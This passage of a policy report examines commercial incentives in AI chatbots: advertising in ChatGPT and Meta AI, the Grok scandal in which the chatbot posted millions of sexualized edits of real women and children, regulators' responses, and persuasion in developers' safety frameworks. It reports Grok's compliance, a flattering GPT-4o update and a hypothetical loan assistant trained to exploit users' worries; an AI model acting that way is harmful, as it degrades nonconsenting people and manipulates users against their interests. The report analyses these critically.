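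Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show ads. How much this exclusion protects users depends on how Meta handles conversations that also cover other topics. If a user asks for easy trails after a heart attack, Meta could ignore the illness but still use the interest in hiking. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* points out that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers the chatbot's responses, users' feedback and what other people tell the chatbot about a user. Meta could therefore record information about a person because a friend asked the chatbot for advice about them.

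Under this arrangement, Meta can earn money from a chat that contains no ads, because it learns from the chat what the user might buy. Meta therefore has a reason to build a chatbot that people confide in, even if they spend little time with it.

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic explains its decision to keep ads out of Claude, saying that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses. In its example, a user mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximize time spent and return visits, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one.

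Refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, while most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The refusal also helps Anthropic distinguish its product from a competitor's. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice has tradeoffs and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. It has not ruled out changing this policy, and promises to be transparent about its reasons if it does.

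### What a longer conversation is worth

As with companion apps, advertising rewards extra use more directly than a flat subscription does. Suppose a chatbot company can choose between two versions of its product. The short version settles a typical question in five answers, and the long version adds follow-up questions that extend the conversation to ten answers. Each user has 30 conversations a month, and each answer costs 0.3 cents to compute. Free users see one ad for every five answers, at 25 dollars per thousand views. Subscribers pay 10 dollars a month and see no ads. These numbers are all invented except the ad price, which matches the one Stan reported.

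| Per user, per month | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $0.45 | $0.90 |
| Ad revenue from a free user | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| Profit from a free user | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Profit from a subscriber | $9.55 | $9.10 |

The long version doubles the profit from a free user but costs the company 45 cents for every subscriber. The profit from free users depends on how many ads the company shows. With one ad for every ten answers, each answer would bring in 0.25 cents and cost 0.3 cents, so long conversations would lose money. The company could then shorten the conversations or show more ads.

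The incentive changes when advertisers pay by the click. At $4, one click earns as much as 160 views in this example, so a short conversation that ends with a click on an ad for running shoes would earn far more than a two-hour conversation about the fall of Rome. OpenAI says that bidding for clicks and for outcomes such as purchases now accounts for most campaigns. Its promise not to optimize for time spent therefore addresses only part of the incentive, because a company can also earn more by leading conversations toward things people buy.

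Companies that sell subscriptions also earn more when they retain users. If the long version raised the share of subscribers who renew each month from 90 to 95 percent, the company could expect 50 cents more per subscriber the next month. That is slightly more than the extra 45 cents of computing, so the company would prefer the long version even without ads. Subscription revenue can also rise with use. Plans have usage limits, and Gupta notes that subscribers who reach them sooner may buy extra credits or a more expensive plan.

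Anthropic's argument about engagement therefore applies, in a weaker form, to its own business. OpenAI set its 2025 target for daily users before it had sold any ads in ChatGPT. Ads strengthen the incentive to increase engagement that subscriptions already create, and they give companies another reason to care about what users talk about.

### Ads beside an answer and ads inside it

The best-known evidence of how paid placement can affect choices comes from shopping search. O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues found that the sponsored products Amazon shoppers clicked most were on average 17 percent more expensive and ranked 33 percent lower on Amazon's own measure. Amazon rejects the study's conclusions. A more expensive product may be better, so the higher prices alone do not show that shoppers lost out. The lower ranking is harder to explain by better quality, because it reflects Amazon's own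 judgment of what suited the search.

The study is a closer precedent for paid recommendations within a chatbot's answer than for ads shown below it. On Amazon, sponsored products appear among the search results and take positions that other products would otherwise have. An ad below a ChatGPT answer doesn't change the answer, so a user who ignores the ad loses only a little screen space. If payment affected which products the answer recommended, users would have no unpaid recommendation for comparison.

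In a 2024 experiment reported in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its replies. They gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Participants struggled to notice the ads and rated the answers with unlabeled ads higher. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive, and they trusted the chatbot less.

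The experiment had only about 60 people per version, too few to measure modest differences well, and participants rated answers rather than buying anything. But the result is a concern for companies that rely on user ratings to detect problems, because people cannot object to an influence they have not noticed. An A/B test could therefore make hidden advertising look like an improvement, much as happened with flattery in April 2025. Advertisers in such a product would also pay for a model's persuasiveness, which some developers have tracked as a dangerous capability.

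OpenAI has tested labeled ads below ChatGPT's answers. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but did not explain how it measures trust. It also said that users seldom dismissed ads, which could mean that people find them useful, ignore them, or don't recognize them as ads.

Outsiders could check part of the promise that ads do not influence answers. They could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and count how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after that brand starts to advertise. A rise that appeared only in the accounts with ads would be strong evidence of influence. But even if advertisers have no involvement with the model, OpenAI could choose between two versions of it by how much ad revenue each brings in, then give everyone the one that earns more. This check would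 miss that, because accounts with and without ads would get the same version.

### How the limits have moved

OpenAI has relaxed several of the limits it described in February. It said then that the most relevant ad would come first if several advertisers matched a conversation, but its help page now says the order also depends on bids. At first, ChatGPT showed no ads to people who were logged out or had just generated an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. Logged-out users began to see ads that spring. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* links the change to advertisers' frustration that they could not spend more. OpenAI is now testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

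The ads have also become harder to tell from the answers. They first appeared in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label at the top. By October, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*, the box was gone and a less obvious label sat to one side. An OpenAI spokesperson told AdExchanger that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad" and that ads remain distinct from ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, and in September it began testing chat agents sponsored by businesses.

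In OpenAI's defense, it called the launch a test and said from the beginning that formats would change. None of these changes is evidence that an advertiser has altered an answer, and the more expensive plans still have no ads. The new labels come closest to weakening an original promise, since clear labeling was part of OpenAI's principle that answers stay independent. The other changes fit Anthropic's prediction that once a company depends on advertising, it spreads and blurs boundaries that used to be clear.

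Earlier platforms give users some reason for caution. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* notes that Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011 over its privacy promises, and that an outside firm later obtained data on up to 87 million people. Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI vice president, told an advertising conference that the company would protect users' trust even if that meant less revenue.

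That commitment will probably be tested soon. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue nearly 20 percent below its internal target, and it plans to roll out ads more widely, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* describes a December memo, seen by CNBC, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that revenue would be their most important business metric, ahead of the number of weekly users. A company with that priority can still turn down some ways of earning revenue, but employees who miss a revenue target will have more reason to question such limits.

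Assistants that shop for their users will make it harder to keep ads separate from recommendations. OpenAI's "dots" makes unprompted suggestions and can make purchases. OpenAI told Digiday that it does not use information from a user's dot to target ads and wants to get the unpaid experience right before it considers placing ads there. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* notes that this leaves the possibility open. A user can skip an ad below a chatbot's answer, but may never see the alternatives when an assistant picks a product and buys it.

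Meta says its assistant, Muse, carries no ads. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has instead suggested charging merchants a small fee when Muse helps someone buy, sell or save money, according to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*. Such a fee could also distort recommendations. If Meta took 1% of each sale, it would earn $2 from a $200 hotel room but only $1.20 from a $120 room that suited the traveler just as well. A fixed fee per purchase would remove that difference, though Meta would still earn nothing when Muse advised someone not to travel.

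### The case for free access

The main argument for ads is that they fund access for people who cannot pay. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and the vast majority use the free version. Ads bring in an annualized 2 billion dollars, or less than 2 dollars per weekly user, while a year of ChatGPT Go costs 96 dollars in the United States. Many people who would never pay 96 dollars can tolerate a grocery ad below a recipe. For a student whose family cannot afford a subscription, a chatbot with ads may be much better than one with a strict message limit.

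Free users can also avoid ads by accepting the strict limit, which makes the trade-off unusually explicit. By contrast, people who leave a social network over its advertising usually lose the whole service. The trade-off is still unequal, because any influence the ads have falls on people who do not buy one of the more expensive plans.

OpenAI's argument would be stronger if advertising money clearly went toward wider access. Brockman wrote in his memo that the free and cheaper versions will stay, but he also told employees that if the same spending would bring more weekly users in one region and more expected revenue in another, they should choose the revenue, all else equal. He wrote that OpenAI will sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers first, and that their money helps make those capabilities cheaper for everyone else later.

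## Grok and the sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized pictures, which it then posted publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owned X at the time. Most of the people harmed were not using Grok, so they could not avoid the harm by leaving or paying for a more expensive plan, as ChatGPT users who dislike ads can.

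### The release and the restrictions

Grok has its own account on X, where users can ask it questions or ask it to change an image. On December 29, X introduced a feature for altering photos of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

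At first the feature was free, and Grok often complied with requests to undress people without their consent. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote under a picture of herself. Paul Bouchaud of the research organization AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures in the images he studied, about a third of them political figures. He saw no apparent guardrails against images that could serve as propaganda, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

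X restricted the feature in stages. On January 8 it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said that nobody could use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. As of January 22, the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

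In its first public response, the company put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, X's Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X later said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk accused the United Kingdom of looking for an excuse for censorship.

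### How many images

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualized. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation, reported the highest total.

| Source | Sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" | None given |
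| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 random images, December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children | 3 million of 4.6 million |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. To estimate a total, they applied the resulting share to all the images Grok posted over nine days. CCDH covered 11 days and counted men and children too, so the two totals can differ without either being wrong.

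CCDH's sample was large enough that sampling error could have changed its total by only about 30,000 images in either direction. The total depends far more on CCDH's definition of "sexualized", which included people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, which also describes the definition. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and some of the people may have been wearing swimwear in the original photo. The estimate of 3 million therefore doesn't measure how many images were non-consensual.

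The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled them up to about 23,000, so each represented roughly 230 images on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, and mistaking 20 young adults for children would have inflated the estimate by about 4,600. Even the low end of the range would be a very large number for a mainstream product to publish in 11 days. On January 15, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

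Tools for making such images existed before, but Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said none had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more sexualized images than that on an average day by either estimate, though the comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a picture.

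### Misuse and the three tests

Users chose the photos and asked for the changes, so this was misuse. But the same harm can also involve a commercialization risk, which arises from what the company did. While the EU was debating its ban, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) made the sensible proposal that companies should not be liable for misuse by others if they have taken appropriate precautions and their systems do not explicitly facilitate such images. Under that standard, a user who defeats a working filter after hours of effort would bear the responsibility alone. Grok's users, however, produced millions of images through ordinary requests in public, which is hard to explain as clever attacks on a well-protected system.

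The harm from these images is also a clearer example of an externality than the harm from flattery or from chatbots pressuring users not to leave, which falls partly on users. The women pictured got nothing from Grok, and leaving X would not have protected them because someone else could still upload their photos.

By the three tests above, a commercial decision clearly contributed. The company put an image editor inside a social network, its owner promoted the editor, and use multiplied. On January 6, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. But he did not mention the images, and other events could have drawn people to X that week. French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's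 Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Their suspicion is not a finding, and Musk could have posted the bikini picture simply because he thought it was funny.

A safer design was also available. Statement's *EU crackdown on ‘nudify’ apps* describes a reporter's informal test in which ChatGPT and Gemini refused to make a deepfake, but the request included the word "deepfake", which may have made refusal more likely. Better evidence is that X blocked most requests for bikinis on Grok's account within about two weeks of releasing the feature. It could presumably have done so before the release, or refused to edit photos of real people until it had a working filter.

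The third test, that the safer design would have reduced the company's revenue or growth, or slowed it down, has the least evidence. Holding the feature back for testing would have taken time, and stricter limits would have meant fewer images, as the January 8 restriction showed. But fewer images would not necessarily have meant less revenue. The company may have lost advertisers over the scandal, while charging for the feature may have brought in subscribers. No public record shows that xAI rejected a safeguard for commercial reasons.

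According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users and argues that xAI removed guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A commercial cause is plausible, since a tiny safety team saves money, but it is not established. The team's size could also reflect carelessness or a sincere belief that chatbots should refuse less. Edginess is particularly hard to classify because it could be both Musk's personal taste and the way Grok competes with blander chatbots.

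### Investigations in Britain and the European Union

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 18 million pounds or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

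Nine months later the case was still open, and Ofcom had not announced a provisional finding against X. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that users who had not verified their age could sometimes see pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. X had restricted Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, so public and regulatory pressure may have changed the product long before any ruling.

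The British law also has a gap. It covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom had authority over Grok's public replies on X because X is a social network, but it might not have authority over a chatbot that made the same picture in a private conversation.

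In late January the European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. The DSA uses this term for risks from a platform, such as the spread of illegal content, while the EU AI Act uses it for risks from the most capable models. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether it should have submitted a special risk report before adding them, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission had fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and limits on researchers' access to data, but that fine did not concern Grok.

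The duty to report before deployment resembles the testing developers do under frontier safety frameworks, except that the duty concerns what a feature will do on a particular platform. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026.

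In these cases, Ofcom and the Commission relied on laws about what a platform does about harmful content, whatever software produces it, rather than on rules for frontier models. They therefore did not need to show that Grok had a dangerous new capability.

India, Malaysia and the United States also opened investigations, and regulators in Brazil, Canada and Hong Kong either did the same or expressed concern. The most concrete early legal change was in Britain, where the government sped up a law that makes creating such deepfakes a crime, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. The law applies to the person who makes an image, so it does not settle what the company owes the people pictured.

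### The EU ban on AI systems for intimate imagery

The European Union responded by amending the AI Act to ban such systems. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to revise the law did not include a ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added one after the Grok scandal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026.

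The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from putting two kinds of AI system on the market. The first is a system intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second is a system built for other purposes that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes. Companies must also correct misuse they observe or learn about from others.

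The second category has much the same boundary as AlgorithmWatch's proposal. A company can still build a powerful image editor, and a single successful attack on its filters does not by itself make the system illegal. But the company cannot simply blame its users if it left out safeguards against misuse it should have expected. Regulators do not have to prove that it left them out for profit. Although the rule is part of the AI Act, it applies whether or not a model is at the frontier, so it covers a crude undressing app as well as a leading chatbot.

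The ban would not cover every image in the Grok scandal. For adults, it excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures that caused the outrage showed women in bikinis, including Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Some of those may fall outside the ban, depending on what the bikini left exposed. The narrow definition protects ordinary uses such as trying on swimwear virtually, but a company could comply with it and still let strangers turn a woman's photo into a picture meant to humiliate her.

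Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the ones it had. For Grok on X she has a good case, because the DSA already applied. But the DSA does not cover a stand-alone undressing app, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out, whereas the ban does. The two laws are also connected, because when an AI system is part of a very large platform, the Commission's review under the AI Act starts with the platform's DSA risk assessments and audits. If X can leave Grok out of those reports, the Commission will start its review with very little information.

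Breaking the ban can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent undressing apps from spreading through their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to research by a German think tank reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national authorities meant to enforce the AI Act.

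## Persuasion as a tracked risk in developers' safety frameworks

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI's frontier safety framework covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI then moved persuasion to its other policies, and five months later Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its own framework. Both companies worried mainly about people using a model to manipulate others on a large scale. Their policies apply less clearly to a company that manipulates its own customers.

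### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them, and the category included tests for deception. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI was concerned partly because a model could produce any amount of it, up to the model's own level of skill, at almost no cost.

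OpenAI set four levels of persuasion risk by comparing a model with human persuaders. It based its decisions on the level a model reached with safeguards in place.

| Level | A model is as persuasive as | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release allowed |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Release allowed |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | No release, but development may continue |
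| Critical | Someone who could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No further development |

These levels depended on what a model could do, regardless of who used it or why, so in principle they also applied to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI expected a Medium model to affect politics and marketing much as a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce would, but its rules still allowed it to release one. The High level would have been hard to test for because OpenAI did not explain how to recognize a country-wide change agent. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

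### The April 2025 revision

In the second version of its safety framework, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not meet the framework's criteria for inclusion and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. It also planned to keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being.

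OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. The severity threshold barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so it does not explain why persuasion no longer qualified. In 2023, OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. In 2025, it changed "many" to "thousands".

OpenAI has a better case on the other criteria. An anonymous AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a chemical or biological weapon. Propaganda also existed long before language models. Unlike the release of a pathogen, a bad decision by voters can sometimes be reversed at the next election.

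These reasons for not tracking persuasion do not explain why OpenAI dropped it from the framework entirely. The same revision created "research categories" for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there and could have done the same with persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to this omission in particular, having considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first version. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, or address it through its usage rules.

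The Model Spec offers weaker protection than a tracked category because it does not guarantee a test before release. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but within two weeks of the revision, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update without first testing it for sycophancy.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October 2026 and made "human agency" one of its five core values, so its models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. A manipulative product would conflict with that value. But OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

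OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite announced in August 2026 to Astra's cyber capabilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the April 2025 version as the framework in force, with a link to its announcement.

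### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU code

Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. Under *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a model reaches it if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with the model. The likely result must also be additional harm at "severe scale". The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this capability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), so it evidently thinks testing is feasible.

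Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still classifies harmful manipulation as misuse. It also introduced lower "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. These trigger a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, only those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA covered persuasion. Anthropic's policy at the time, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, covered weapons, cyber operations and autonomous AI research. Unusually, NVIDIA also considers a model's intended use, which brings its assessment closer to the product that people encounter.

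The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must base the tiers on the model's capabilities but may also consider what it tends to do.

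After removing persuasion from one document, OpenAI covered manipulation in another, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU code and California's law on frontier models. The framework defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", such as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It sets three tiers for each of the other systemic risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. The missing tiers are hard to reconcile with the code, although the document is only a public summary and OpenAI may have given regulators more detail.

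### A loan assistant under each policy

Suppose a frontier model developer uses its model in a free budgeting assistant with 20 million users. Lenders pay the developer for every loan a user takes out. The developer trains the model using data on which conversations end in a loan, and the model learns to exploit each user's worries. For example, it tells a father how disappointed his children will be if he cancels their vacation.

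Ten percent of users take out a loan each year, but only 7 percent would with another version trained to help people keep to their budgets. The 600,000 extra borrowers lose an average of 400 dollars each, or 240 million dollars in total. If the company knew this and chose the version that sold more loans, the harm would pass all three tests for a commercialization risk.

| Policy | What crosses the line | Would it catch the loan assistant? |
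|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | High persuasive ability, for any purpose | Only if the model reached High |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Persuasion is not tracked | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 and 2026 | Potential misuse in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm | Probably not |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Persuasion is not covered | No |
| EU code | Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk | Possibly, if the product were large enough |
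| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Distortion of behavior that risks severe harm | Probably not |

OpenAI's 2023 rules would have barred the company from releasing a model rated High for persuasion, even if it planned to use the model only for budgeting advice. A model as persuasive as a competent salesperson would have been rated Medium and could have been released, though it could do a lot of damage over 20 million conversations. The ratings covered how persuasive a model was, but not how many people it would talk to, what it would tell them to do or who would profit.

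Under Google DeepMind's definition, decisions about debt could qualify as a high-stakes context, and a lender that adapted another developer's model for this purpose would arguably be misusing it. The term "misuse" fits less well when the developer itself designs the product to work this way. The harm is also probably too small to count as severe.

Size would also be an obstacle under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. With 500 million users, the loan assistant would cost people 6 billion dollars a year, but that total would be spread across 15 million separate loans.

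The EU code could most easily cover such a case, because a company could define a risk tier by a model's propensity to manipulate. But each company drafts its own tiers, and a company that earns money from manipulation has little reason to make them strict. The AI Act separately prohibits some manipulative systems, whatever model they use, so EU law might cover the loan assistant even if the code did not.

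OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes sense here because a test of the underlying model would not reveal that lenders pay for each loan, but a review of real conversations might show the pressure on users. The review would help only if the company looked for manipulation by its own product as well as by outsiders.

### Experiments on persuasive ability

The best evidence on how models compare with skilled people at persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions. It included four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

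In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information.

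The human persuaders ranged from randomly recruited people to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead |
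|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models shifted opinions by about 13 points, more than any human group did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person.

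The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much participants' opinions changed, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing when their conversation partner had made things up. Customers who cannot detect a commercial product's false claims will not punish the company for them.

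The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a one-pound bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments. Among participants from those experiments who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

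On OpenAI's 2023 scale, the models had passed the benchmark for Medium, since their effect was almost three times that of a randomly chosen person. They were far from Critical, because about half of the people who started out opposed were not persuaded, even on an ordinary policy question. These results don't show whether the models had reached High. The experiments weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure before release, because they show that researchers can measure its effect on people. Estimating severe harm from that effect is still difficult.

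### Why persuasive ability is not yet a commercial harm

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade, so their results show what a model can do on request, not how often ChatGPT or a shopping assistant tries to persuade anyone in normal use. A company can use a highly persuasive model in a product that never pushes a sale, and it can do harm with a much weaker model trained to exploit lonely or indebted people.

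Changing someone's mind is also not harmful in itself. The model that raised donations to Save the Children may have done some good, and the same skill could help a doctor's chatbot persuade a patient to keep taking their medicine. In the loan assistant example, a persuasion experiment would measure the extra 3 percent of users who borrow, but not the harm, which is the 400 dollars each of them is assumed to lose. If the loans had paid for car repairs that let people keep their jobs, the extra borrowing could have been a benefit.

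To measure the harm, a trial of the two versions of the assistant would have to compare users' debts, missed payments and regret as well as the number of loans. Only the company could easily run such a trial, and it might not want to know the result.

The experimental setting may exaggerate the effect in some ways. Participants were paid, and the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, whereas a customer can close the app after one irritating message. Participants also talked with strangers about proposals that many may not have cared much about. People may be harder to persuade when their own money is at stake, and the donation experiment involved only one pound.

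The effect fades, which is less reassuring for commerce than for politics. A political campaign that changes someone's mind in January gains little if the change has worn off by a November election. But a lender only needs the user to stay persuaded until they sign, and the user may still be making payments long after the effect has worn off.

### O'Reilly's warning about advertising

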